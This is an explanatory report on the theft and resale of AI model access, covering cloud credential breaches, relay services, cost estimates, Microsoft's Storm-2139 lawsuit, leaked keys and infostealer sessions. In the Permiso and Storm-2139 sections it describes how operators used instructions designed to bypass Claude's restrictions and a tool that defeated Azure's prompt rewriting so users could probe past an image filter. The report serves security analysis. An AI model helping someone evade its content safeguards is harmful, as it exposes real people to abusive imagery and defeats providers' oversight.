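Much of this evidence depends on prices, and listings in criminal markets are an unreliable source for them. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, asked why anyone would sell a stolen card number for a few dollars if it gave access to thousands. A seller who could get the money would take it. So either the card is worth much less than the seller claims, because turning it into cash is hard or risky, or the seller is cheating.

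They argued that these were markets for lemons, a term economists take from used cars. A buyer who can't tell good stock from bad will pay only for average quality. Sellers of good stock then get less than it is worth, so they leave. Average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. Eventually the open market consists mostly of cheats and newcomers, while capable criminals deal with partners they trust. If that is right, multiplying the number of advertised cards by their advertised balances gives an enormous and meaningless estimate of losses.

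Levchenko and colleagues noted in 2011 that the hypothesis was still untested. The Twitter purchases offer a partial test in a different market. The results are mixed, because cheating raised the cost of doing business but did not destroy the market. Eight merchants tried to pass off duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. The researchers left the passwords unchanged, and after the sale someone logged back into 10% of the accounts and 6% went to another buyer. Yet nearly every order arrived, most of the accounts worked until Twitter intervened, and the price stayed stable for months.

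Twitter accounts were cheap and easy to check, which probably helped the market work. A buyer could log in at once, and could try a different merchant next time for a few dollars. Forums also had trusted reviewers who vetted new sellers. Someone who buys model access can check just as quickly that a key returns answers, but it is harder to tell whether the seller has substituted a different model.

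## The cloud account thefts of 2024

Much of the early evidence about stolen model access comes from the accounts thieves broke into, where investigators could sometimes read what people were asking the models. Researchers who studied spam and fake accounts, by contrast, could pose as customers.

The practice began a little before it got its name. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* describes people in 2023 who advertised OpenAI keys they had found in other people's code on a Discord chat server for ChatGPT enthusiasts. One of them was giving away access to an account with a $150,000 usage limit, partly through a second server with more than 500 members. By 2024, thieves were targeting whole cloud accounts, and some wanted payment for access.

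### The attack that got a name

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an attack that researchers at Sysdig had recently observed. Intruders broke into a web server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied the cloud credentials they found there. Such credentials can also give access to a company's stored files and rented machines, but these intruders targeted the models. They tried to use Anthropic's Claude through the victim's account, and their tools included a script for checking credentials against ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the model platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The script checked what each credential gave access to and how much usage the account allowed, without sending a model any real prompts.

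The evidence for a commercial motive was the relay software. The script referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program for running a relay, and some requests made with the stolen credentials carried a label matching that program. Brucato concluded that the intruders intended to sell access, but acknowledged that they might want the models' answers as training data. Krebs on Security (2024), a cybercrime news site, later went further than Brucato, writing that Sysdig's researchers had found the attackers selling access.

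A case published a month later came closer to showing an actual sale. *Detecting AI resource-hijacking with Composite Alerts* (2024), by Lacework, another cloud security company, describes an intrusion into a customer's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Using credentials that were probably stolen, the intruder created a new administrator and logged in. Within a minute the intruder was looking through Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use Claude and other models. Lacework traced some of the requests that followed to a relay named Scylla, whose website gave contact details for buying access with Bitcoin or Monero. Lacework's software had raised its first alert several weeks earlier, but the customer had not fully dealt with the problem.

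### Where $46,000 a day comes from

Brucato's report is best known for its estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. It is a worst case, and the arithmetic is simple:

daily ceiling = tokens per minute × price per token × 1,440 minutes × regions

AWS runs Bedrock in several regions, and a thief can use more than one at once. Brucato based the estimate on Claude 2, which cost $0.008 per thousand tokens sent to it and $0.024 per thousand it generated, and averaged the two prices to get $0.016. With a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, a thief could run up charges of $8 a minute in one region, which comes to $11,520 a day, or $46,080 a day across four regions.

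In September 2024 Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for a thief using Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive model. Sysdig didn't publish its calculation, but the model's higher prices account for most of the increase. *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (Willison, 2024) lists them as $15 per million tokens sent and $75 per million generated, an average of $45, compared with $16 for Claude 2. Brucato's formula gives $129,600 a day at that average price, or $103,680 with a quota of 400,000 tokens a minute, the default that AWS listed for Opus in its main US East region in 2026.

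Neither number comes from a victim's bill. They are ceilings on what a thief could spend by running at the limit in four regions, all day, with nobody noticing. They also move a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Model | Tokens per minute in each region | Tokens priced as | Ceiling per day, four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 500,000 | half input, half output | $46,080 |
| Claude 2 | 200,000 | half input, half output | $18,432 |
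| Claude 2 | 500,000 | all input | $23,040 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 500,000 | half input, half output | $129,600 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 400,000 | half input, half output | $103,680 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 400,000 | all input | $34,560 |

The quota of 200,000 is real. A developer using the Tokyo region gave it as the limit in a question on AWS's support forum, *[AWS Bedrock] ThrottlingException occurs randomly for Claude-2.1 Runtime*, and complained that Bedrock was refusing requests at a small fraction of it. A thief might have had requests refused in the same way.

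The even split between input and output is harder to defend. Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so input piles up much faster than output. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) gives supporting data from the statistics page of a relay that sold 30 days' access for $30. The relay had handled 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days, or nearly 17,000 tokens per prompt. If half of those were output, the average reply would have been more than 6,000 words long, and few people chat with replies of that length.

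The relay's counter, which priced every token as input, put the usage at $21,868. Sysdig again applied the half-and-half average and estimated almost $50,000. The true value at list price was probably much nearer the lower figure, about $4,800 a day. More than four-fifths of that was for Claude through AWS, and the relay listed only one AWS key at the time. Unless the operator had already used up and discarded other AWS keys, a single account owner was paying for most of the service.

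Thefts on the scale of the ceilings did come later, as METR (2026) found.

### What people asked the models

Sysdig spent several months in 2024 recording what thieves did on Bedrock, and published its report in September. The thieves had been making hundreds of requests a day, but they made 61,000 within three hours on July 11 and another 15,000 on July 24, out of a total of just over 85,000. Sysdig reported that requests rose tenfold during July and that the number of internet addresses involved doubled over the first half of the year.

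Nearly nine-tenths of the requests came on those two days, so the tenfold rise could be the work of one or two busy relays and is weak evidence that more people were stealing access. The number of addresses isn't much better evidence, since thieves often hide behind services that lend them new ones. Lacework counted 51 addresses while tracking the threat it described, and many came from such services.

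About 95% of the prompts were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as though it were a character in a story, and most of these conversations were sexual. Many people have such conversations through SillyTavern, a free program that supplies the characters and the chat window, but users must bring their own access to a model. Long conversations with an expensive model cost a lot, and Sysdig found that a market in access had grown up to supply these users.

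Sysdig also found that 80% of a filtered set of about 4,800 prompts were in English, 10% were in Korean, and the rest were in Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. The report doesn't explain the filter, which may have removed the role-play. If it did, the percentages describe the other users.

One prompt in Russian contained enough detail to place its writer at a university in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services after the invasion of Ukraine. The student was working on a diploma project, a chatbot that would let students look up their timetables and grades. Sysdig called this person "the attacker", but thought the prompt had probably come through a bot hosted outside Russia. A student using such a bot may not have stolen anything, or known that someone else had. Sysdig saw many other prompts in Russian, but only this one could be tied to a place, and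 many Russian speakers live in countries where the models are sold.

The remaining prompts varied. One user wanted help with the last part of a puzzle to get a perfect score. Others had Claude read the text in images, mainly adult ones. Another user asked a model to write a program to collect and save large numbers of answers from Claude 3 Opus. This would be consistent with gathering training data, the second motive Brucato had considered.

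### Permiso's bait

*When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security company Permiso, describes one such service in more detail. Permiso had seen thieves use clients' Bedrock accounts since February 2024, mostly after someone at the client had left a key on GitHub, the code-sharing site. None of these clients had been recording prompts, which Bedrock records only if the customer turns recording on. So in June Permiso set up a decoy AWS account, known as a honeypot, turned on recording and left a key to the account in a file on GitHub.

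People were trying the key on Bedrock within minutes. The attempts continued on a modest scale for almost six weeks, from twelve networks. On August 5 one user's traffic jumped, and over two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all from one address in Moldova. The prompts showed that somebody was running a commercial-style role-play service on the account, with instructions designed to bypass Claude's restrictions. Nearly all the conversations were sexual, and a small percentage involved the sexual exploitation of children.

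Ian Ahl, who led Permiso's threat research, told Krebs on Security that the operators of such chat services charge users a subscription. Permiso could not establish which service had used its key. Almost every character name its researchers looked up also appeared on Chub, a site where people create and share role-play characters. Chub replied that its own models ran on its own infrastructure and that anyone could use its characters elsewhere with their own keys. That is plausible, and the matching names don't show whether Chub used Permiso's key.

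The bill was $3,500, mostly for the 75,000 requests, which cost less than five cents each on average. The charges averaged $1,750 a day over two days, about 4% of Brucato's daily ceiling.

AWS noticed the exposed key on the day Permiso published it, and sent a warning. On August 1 it placed the key under restrictions meant for compromised credentials, but these did not cover Bedrock until October 2, so the role-play service could start up four days later, on August 5. AWS blocked the abuse about 35 hours after the traffic jumped, and 42 days after the first malicious use. The 42-day figure is not a good estimate of how long an ordinary theft lasts, because Permiso was deliberately ignoring the warnings. AWS complained to Krebs on Security that the researchers had disregarded basic security practice and opted not to act.

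Account owners could already use a stronger defence, a policy set above the level of the individual account that denies access to models. In November 2024 the security company Wiz found an intruder trying to use Bedrock in several organisations' AWS accounts, as described in its *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity*. At one organisation the intruder had full administrator rights and created three new users in turn, but none could run a model because the organisation had set such a policy. The form that AWS customers had to fill in before using some models was little obstacle, and the intruders Permiso described completed it, often giving the web address of a Brazilian company.

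### Who the buyers were

The people who broke into accounts and ran relays in 2024 look like criminals running a business, but few of the users whose prompts investigators read seem to have needed the model for fraud or hacking. Most wanted free access, content the model's maker had tried to prevent, or a model that nobody would sell them where they lived. Their use could still be harmful, and Ahl described part of what he read as "very illegal stuff".

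Price alone probably doesn't explain the thefts. Chub's homepage offered people banned from OpenAI unlimited use of uncensored models from $5 a month, but role-players kept using stolen access to Claude. They may have thought Claude wrote better, or they may not have known that their subscription service ran on a stolen account. A lower list price from Anthropic would not have helped the student in Russia.

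The prompts can't show how many buyers were of each kind. Role-players send messages for hours, whereas a fraudster may need only a few well-written emails, so 95% of the prompts could come from a much smaller share of the users. All 75,000 requests that Permiso recorded may have come from the customers of a single service. Criminals with something to hide are also less likely to appear in these records, because some relay operators avoid accounts whose owners record prompts. Sysdig noted this limitation in its own data, which cover only the thieves who hadn't checked whether prompts were being recorded. Both companies were watching Bedrock, so they learned little about people using keys stolen from OpenAI or Google.

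The trade has since grown larger than anything these decoys recorded. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that relays can make tens of millions of calls a day.

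## Storm-2139: a modified image tool run on stolen Azure keys

Sysdig and Permiso could read the prompts sent through stolen accounts but could rarely identify the people who sent them. Microsoft tried to identify some of them by suing ten unnamed people in December 2024. It alleged that they had used its customers' stolen keys to make thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft tracks the group as Storm-2139.

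Most of the detail comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which gives only one side's allegations. Early in the case, before Microsoft had named anyone, the court let the company seize a website. That order didn't decide whether any particular person had broken the law.

### A tool for getting past the filter

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, sells access to OpenAI's models. In 2024 these included DALL-E, which turns written descriptions into images. Microsoft limited who could buy access and required customers to give accurate names and contact details. A filter checked both the description and the resulting image for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Only customers with special approval from Microsoft could take full control of it. Azure also rewrote descriptions before DALL-E used them, partly to limit images of public figures.

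According to the complaint, the group got around these restrictions with two programs. One, de3u, let users describe an image and choose its settings without writing code. It sent each request to the other, a relay called OAI Reverse Proxy, which forwarded it to Azure using a stolen key.

De3u was designed to stop Azure from rewriting the user's description, and it showed when the filter had refused one. Microsoft alleges that these features, together with the stolen access, let the group find ways around the filter. De3u helped users avoid the filter but did not remove it from DALL-E. The complaint doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

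The relay program seems to have had broader uses than carrying de3u's traffic to Azure, which the complaint says it was designed specifically to do. Months earlier, Brucato had found a thief's script that referred to a free program of the same name, and the complaint itself mentions versions that reached models from Google and several other companies. Anyone who lost one relay could set up another from the same code.

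### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the blog post that accompanied the amended complaint, divides the group into three. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often with different levels of service and payment, and users made the images. The complaint is more specific about who did what. (American courts use "Doe" for a defendant whose name is unknown or withheld.)

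| Defendant | Apparent location | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") | Iran | Controlled de3u's web page and source code, and had stolen Azure keys |
| Doe 2 (claims since dropped) | Illinois | Had access to the relay program |
| Doe 3 ("Sekrit") | Austria | Had links to Aitism, the website that Microsoft seized |
| Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") | Hong Kong | Kept a version of the relay for Google's cloud, and had access to what appear to be stolen Google keys |
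| Alan Krysiak ("Drago") | United Kingdom | Had relay addresses, stolen credentials and a version of the relay for Azure and other companies' services |
| Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") | Vietnam | Controlled similar relay addresses, credentials and software |
| Does 4–7 | Not given | Used the tools to make harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities |
| Does 8–10 | Argentina, Paraguay, Denmark | Used the stolen access, but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's terms |

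The roles overlap. The blog post calls all four named people the primary developers of the tools, but its diagram lists only Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. The complaint accuses Yuen of distributing the tools and belonging to the criminal enterprise, but accuses only the others of breaking into Azure's computers.

It is even less clear who sold access. The complaint says that Yadegarnia, Tấn, Krysiak, Doe 3 "and/or" Yuen did, which leaves open whether any particular one of them took money. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a message to Microsoft's lawyers about a Discord server, allegedly run by Krysiak, that offered Azure access for over $100. The sender wrote that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything."

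Microsoft's post reproduces what looks like the same message, which describes a relay with more than 3,500 users and a website called Scylla that sold Azure keys. Lacework had traced stolen Bedrock use to a relay named Scylla in 2024, so the informant may have known something about the trade. But the user count is unverified, and Microsoft suspected that several of the people who wrote in were group members trying to shift the blame. If the informant was right about the first defendants, some of the group may have been giving access away, as one person Vice described in 2023 had done.

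The source of the keys is also uncertain. The blog post says the group scraped exposed credentials from public sources. The complaint says the precise way the defendants got all of the keys is unknown, but it alleges systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

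### From stolen keys to named defendants

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited content, and then found that the keys were stolen. According to the complaint, the abuse lasted from July 26 to at least September 17, about seven and a half weeks, and would have gone on longer if Microsoft hadn't cancelled and replaced the customers' credentials. The group had several keys and the complaint doesn't say how long each lasted, so these dates don't show how quickly any one key was revoked. The abuse may also have begun before Microsoft noticed it.

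Microsoft sued three months later, on December 19, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It filed under seal, according to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), so the defendants had no public warning. The court then authorised the seizure of Aitism, which had been part of the relay network.

The papers became public on January 10, 2025. That day Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, explained the purpose of the seizure in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. Microsoft wanted to gather evidence about who ran the service and learn how the service made money, and it planned to disrupt any further infrastructure it found.

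The Hacker News' *AI for Harmful Content Creation* (2025) reports that Microsoft alleges the defendants, after losing the website, tried to delete web pages about de3u, its GitHub repository and parts of the relay network. In chat channels that Microsoft was monitoring, people speculated about who the Does were. One wrote that Fiz had leaked a real name on code-hosting sites. Others posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

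Microsoft filed the amended complaint on February 27, seventy days after the original. The company named four people and dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It had also identified, but didn't name, someone in Florida, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to police in the United States and abroad. SecurityWeek reported that there were users in the US, Britain, Denmark, Russia, Turkey and South America.

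There seems to have been no public news of a judgment, arrest or conviction since then, as of late 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases that runs to June 2026, calls the group FizzDogg and claims that the action "severed the group's revenue streams". It mentions no arrests or court findings against the members, although it does report such outcomes in other cases. Police made arrests in Nigeria after Microsoft acted against a phishing service called RaccoonO365, and an Egyptian court jailed members of another phishing group for two to three years. The Storm-2139 case may still have ended without publicity, since a court can enter a default judgment against defendants who don't answer, and nobody has to announce it.

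### Free use, fewer limits and someone else's name

Stolen keys did more for de3u's users than save them money. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter will often need several attempts, and each has an expected cost:

cost of an attempt = price of the request + chance that Microsoft flags it × loss if Microsoft does

Microsoft monitors each Azure account for abuse. When it confirms a pattern of harmful requests, it emails the customer, and it can suspend the customer's access if the problem continues. People using their own accounts therefore risk losing access if they keep making harmful requests. When someone uses a stolen key, Microsoft warns or suspends the key's owner instead, so the user can keep trying until the key stops working.

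The stolen keys and the modified tool were worth more together than separately. Users could experiment with the filter for free, and using someone else's account removed most of the risk. A lower price from Microsoft would have made little difference to people who wanted sexual images of celebrities, because Microsoft wouldn't sell them those images at any price.

Three of the seven users in the amended complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's terms. They may have wanted free images, or access they couldn't get themselves. Seven people are too few to generalise from, and they probably overrepresent rule-breakers, because Microsoft's investigation began with prohibited images.

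Microsoft alleges that the defendants acted at least partly to avoid paying for access. It is hard to say how much they saved, because the complaint doesn't give any victim's bill and values the stolen services only at more than $5,000. That figure matches a legal threshold for this kind of claim and could be far below the true value. It is about a tenth of Brucato's ceiling for a single day.

Microsoft's claim for damages is much larger, but we can infer little about usage from it. US copyright law allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing an access control, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 such acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft makes a second claim of similar size for distributing the tools.

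Bundling in help with avoiding the filter might raise the resale ratio, *r*, in the earlier formula for a thief's takings, but forbidden images draw attention and may shorten the revocation time, *T*. Microsoft discovered these thefts because of what the users were making. A relay whose customers only wanted help with their code might have kept the same keys for longer.

The users' anonymity also had limits. Microsoft saw the key owner's account, but the relay logged the descriptions users entered and saved a copy of each image they made. Users had to trust the operator with a record of the activity they would most want to hide, and anyone who obtained the relay's files could read that record.

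### What a court in Virginia could do

The four named defendants appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. Microsoft argued that a Virginia court had jurisdiction over them partly because the organisations that manage .org and .net addresses are in Reston, Virginia, and partly because the relay saved its images on a computer in the state. The argument about addresses would give Virginia courts jurisdiction over almost any owner of a .org site, and a defendant who appeared in court might well dispute it.

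Defendants in such cases often don't appear in court. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a federal court in New York entered a default judgment against the unknown operators of a botnet called Necurs and made permanent an injunction that Microsoft had won eighteen months earlier. Defendants who do appear can still lose by default. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* describes two defendants who got a first default set aside by arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over them. They then failed to cooperate in handing over evidence, and the judge entered a default judgment against them.

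Domain seizures work without the defendants because the court can give its orders to the companies that control the addresses. They can also be fast. In Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a case about two kinds of malware, the court issued a restraining order one day after the complaint. The defendants got notice electronically, and the court issued a longer-lasting injunction within a month. But a Virginia judgment for $6 million in damages is probably worth very little against someone in Iran who has no assets in the US.

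A court can approve a seizure this quickly partly because it hears only one side, which can harm bystanders. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a judge to let it seize domains belonging to No-IP, an internet company, without telling No-IP first. Just over a week later, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out at the time, Microsoft conceded that No-IP had not been working with the criminals Microsoft was pursuing. The risk looks smaller in the Storm-2139 case, where Microsoft seized a single site that allegedly had a role in the relay network.

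It is much harder to tell whether the seizure reduced theft. Microsoft cites the group's panic and infighting as signs of a powerful deterrent. These reactions are good evidence that people were frightened, but they may just choose a new alias and be more careful. Microsoft published no count of stolen keys or active relays before and after the seizure. It did estimate that seizing the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based seller of fake Microsoft accounts, cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

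Spammers and booter operators often replaced lost sites quickly, and Storm-2139 could probably have done the same, because its relay program was free to copy. People who wanted the images could also run open-weight image models on their own computers, where no provider enforces a filter. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI "Hacking as a Service" Scheme*, "Not sure this ...", which still seems about right.

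The lawsuit was probably more useful for identifying people than for stopping the abuse. By Microsoft's account, replacing the keys had already ended the abuse of those customers' accounts, but Microsoft still knew little about who was responsible. The lawsuit gave the company court-backed powers to gather evidence, and within ten weeks it had identified the people behind four aliases. Sellers who had counted on anonymity then had reason to worry about prosecution, at least in countries whose police would act on a referral.

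In January 2026, Microsoft obtained court orders in both Britain and the US against RedVDS, a service that rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters. Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure* calls this the company's first major civil cybercrime case outside the United States. A British court could do more than one in Virginia to make a defendant living in Britain pay damages or obey an injunction, but it would be no better able to compel a defendant in Iran.

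## Leaked keys and infected computers as sources of supply

Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139 stole the keys it used but doesn't know exactly how. Thieves have two large sources. Developers publish keys by mistake in code, web pages and apps, where strangers can copy them. Infostealers, a type of malware, copy passwords, session tokens and keys from infected computers. Researchers have measured both sources, although some of the largest counts include untested credentials.

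### Keys in public code and web pages

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers published 1,275,105 secrets for AI services on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed secrets. Its count covers every secret its software detected, whether or not the secret still worked. The count also appears to include keys for search and other services that don't run models. GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors during 2025, so part of the increase probably comes from improved detection.

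*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes a similar criticism of GitGuardian's count of all secrets for 2024, 23.8 million, calling it a vendor measurement rather than a census. The company's count for 2025 was 28.65 million, which is about 21% higher, but it reports a rise of 34%, perhaps because it recounted the earlier year.

Leaked secrets can keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. This is compatible with Fishbein's finding that nearly all the AI keys in VirusTotal files no longer worked, because GitGuardian started with working secrets, whereas many of Fishbein's keys may have stopped working before anyone uploaded the files.

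Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, tested the keys they found on the front pages of about 10 million websites. They found 1,037 strings in OpenAI's key format, of which 181 still worked. These appeared on 256 sites. They also found 283 working AWS credentials, some of which may have given access to models through Bedrock.

On many of the websites, the software that packages a site's code for the browser had copied the key from private settings into the web page, so a scan of the original code could miss it. One developer admitted to disguising keys so that scanning tools wouldn't flag them.

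Demir and colleagues emailed the owners and checked again. Within two weeks, about half of the exposed credentials of all kinds had disappeared from the sites, but owners had revoked only 26%. After almost six months, the share revoked had risen to about 44%. Deleting a key from a page doesn't remove the copies that thieves or web archives already have. App developers make the same mistake, according to research described in the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*.

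### Map keys that opened Gemini

Some victims had published their keys on Google's advice. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in web pages, because they mainly identified which project to bill. But if a developer put a Maps key on a website and a colleague later switched on Gemini in the same project, anyone who copied the key could use it to run Gemini at the owner's expense. The Brazilian family with the tyre shop described much the same problem in the title of their forum post.

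In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that 2,863 working keys on public web pages had gained access to Gemini. Leon found the keys, some of which belonged to Google, in a November 2025 archive of the web. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked secrets.

Google initially told Leon that this was intended behaviour. It reclassified the problem as a bug in early December 2025, after seeing examples from its own sites, and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini that month. A more general fix did not come until June 19, 2026, when Gemini stopped accepting keys that were not restricted to specific services, according to a notice from Google. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) says Google planned to refuse all keys of the old type by September.

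In the months before the June change, developers told Truffle Security about unexpected bills, including one of $10,000 and one of $1 million. The victims reported these figures themselves, but they illustrate the cost of a slow fix. Google could make thousands of public keys useless to thieves with one change to its service, without waiting for each owner to act.

### What iPhone apps give away

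For *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 444 free iPhone apps with AI features and recorded their traffic. They found that 282 of the apps exposed model access that a stranger could use. Only 54 of these sent a key from the model provider, usually OpenAI.

The other 228 apps sent requests to a server that added the key where users couldn't see it. Providers recommend this design, but it only helps if the server checks who sent each request. For 92 of the apps, the server accepted requests from anyone. For the other 136, it required a token, but the researchers could copy the token from the app's traffic and reuse it. A thief using such a server never sees the provider's key and can do only what the server allows, but the developer still pays for the thief's requests.

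The researchers notified the developers, then repeated the original requests 90 days later. The requests still worked on 66 apps (23%), and the servers of another 78 (28%) refused them. Most of the remaining servers were unreachable or returned errors. The paper's abstract says that 72% "remained exploitable", but that figure must include all the apps whose servers no longer gave a usable answer.

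Even the 28% probably overstates how many apps developers fixed. For 51 of those 78 apps, the server had refused an expired token, and a fresh token from the same app might still have worked. The evidence of a repair is much clearer for the other 27. Developers revoked a key for 15 of them and added a check to an open server for 12.

### A free sample from 5,871 infected computers

Infostealers collect credentials that the owners never published. The malware often arrives with an unofficial download, such as a pirated game, and copies whatever it finds in browsers and files. Criminals sell the results as "logs", usually one folder per infected computer, and give some away to attract subscribers.

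Okta, a company that sells login security, examined one such giveaway in a study published in September 2026. A vendor had released the data on the messaging service Telegram on August 2. It came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries, and included these session tokens:

| Service | Machines | Session tokens | Not expired on August 2 | Share not expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
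| Microsoft, all services | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 | 29% |
| Amazon, including shopping | 245 | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Gamma | 154 | 160 | 131 | 82% |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 79 | 88% |
| Character.ai | 34 | 38 | 31 | 82% |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Poe | 26 | 28 | 25 | 89% |
| Pika | 20 | 20 | 17 | 85% |

About 7% of the machines had an Anthropic token. Okta counted tokens as unexpired based on their dates, so the 164 may not all be working accounts. Some owners may have signed out since, and others may have had only free accounts. OpenAI is missing from the table because it uses a different format. Okta separately found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. Of these and the unencrypted tokens of a similar type, 1,843 had not expired.

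The dump also contained 24 API keys that still worked, about one for every 245 machines. They were for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, and none were for Anthropic. These keys could be worth more to a thief than the 164 Anthropic sessions. A session on a flat-rate subscription mostly gives access to the usage the plan includes, while an API key without a spending cap can run up charges until someone notices.

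Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this is true only if one counts Google's tokens, which also give access to Gmail and Google's other services. The Anthropic figures are better evidence about AI accounts, although one can't tell from a single free dump how common such tokens are on infected computers in general.

Developers' machines seem to be richer targets. GitGuardian analysed data that a malicious software package had stolen from 6,943 machines and found at least 3,760 secrets that still worked, more than one for every two machines. But 59% of the machines were automated build systems rather than personal computers, and many of the working secrets were for GitHub rather than AI services.

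### The August 2026 lockout

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but only when the user signs in. After that, the website accepts a session token in place of both proofs, so a thief with a copy of the token can often get in without passing either check. The site may still require a new login if it detects an unfamiliar device or location.

In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed Claude users whose login sessions had been stolen by infostealer malware. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reports that the company named five malware families on Windows and one on a small number of Macs. Anthropic said the malware had nothing to do with Claude. In the email, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*, the company told users they might have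 noticed that their usage limits "refilled and then drained" while they were away.

Anthropic ended the stolen sessions by signing the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards, and refunded unauthorised charges. A thief with a session can sometimes spend more than the subscription includes, because some users have bought extra usage credits or set their accounts to reload automatically, as eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) explains. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* had described scammers using saved cards to buy gift subscriptions through hijacked accounts.

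None of this removed the malware. If a user signed back in on an infected computer, the malware could steal the new session too, so Anthropic advised people to clean the computer first.

### Why abundant credentials still sell

Anthropic's email, quoted in Security Affairs' *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*, says a bad actor had "now started picking the Claude sessions out" of what the malware had collected. If so, the sessions sat among other stolen data until someone looked for them.

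Okta found software that searches logs for AI sessions. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, adds that sellers advertise stolen tokens along with "checkers", programs that test whether the tokens still work. As with fake Twitter accounts, the real cost depends on how many work, but here it also includes the sorting:

cost per working credential = (price of batch + cost of sorting and checking) ÷ number that work

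When the batch is free, all the work is in sorting and checking it. Demir and colleagues had to test almost six OpenAI-format keys for each one that worked, and the Telegram dump contained 24 working API keys among 7 gigabytes of other material.

Sorting alone probably isn't worth much for long, since anyone can download the same free files and run similar software. Speed and a steady supply of replacements seem harder to copy. Customers who can't do this work themselves have a reason to pay someone who can, and some shops sell credentials they have already checked. None of these studies recorded what sellers earned, so this is an inference from how plentiful the raw material is.

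The free dump may also be a poor guide to what paying subscribers get. Herley and Florêncio's argument about stolen cards suggests that criminals wouldn't give away anything they could easily turn into cash. The vendor may have sold or used the best credentials first, which would make the paid supply better than the free sample.

### Making stolen credentials expire sooner

Removing some of these credentials is unlikely to create a lasting shortage, because developers keep publishing keys and people keep installing malware. Shortening the time each credential works is more promising.

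GitHub checks code for recognisable keys and can block them before publication. This protection is widely used but slower to cover new providers, and GitGuardian attributes the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025 to this delay. Providers can either disable keys that get through, as Anthropic does, or just warn the owner. Google promises fast action against leaked Gemini keys of the new type, according to a copy of its documentation in Tech Dev Notes (2026).

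Warnings are much less effective than automatic revocation. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million of them in 2025, yet many old secrets still work. People tried Permiso's decoy key within minutes, so an owner who reads the email that evening may already be too late. Automatic revocation is faster, but it can break the owner's software. Scanning public code also doesn't find keys in app traffic or on infected computers.

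Short-lived tokens limit the damage wherever the theft happens. Okta recommends giving programs an access token that soon expires, plus a refresh token, kept in protected storage, for obtaining the next one. Malware can steal the refresh token too. Ordinary API keys from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't expire by themselves, and Gao and colleagues found 30 apps whose supposedly temporary tokens still worked after 90 days. Some tokens had no expiry date, some had one that the server didn't enforce, and one was valid for 100 years.

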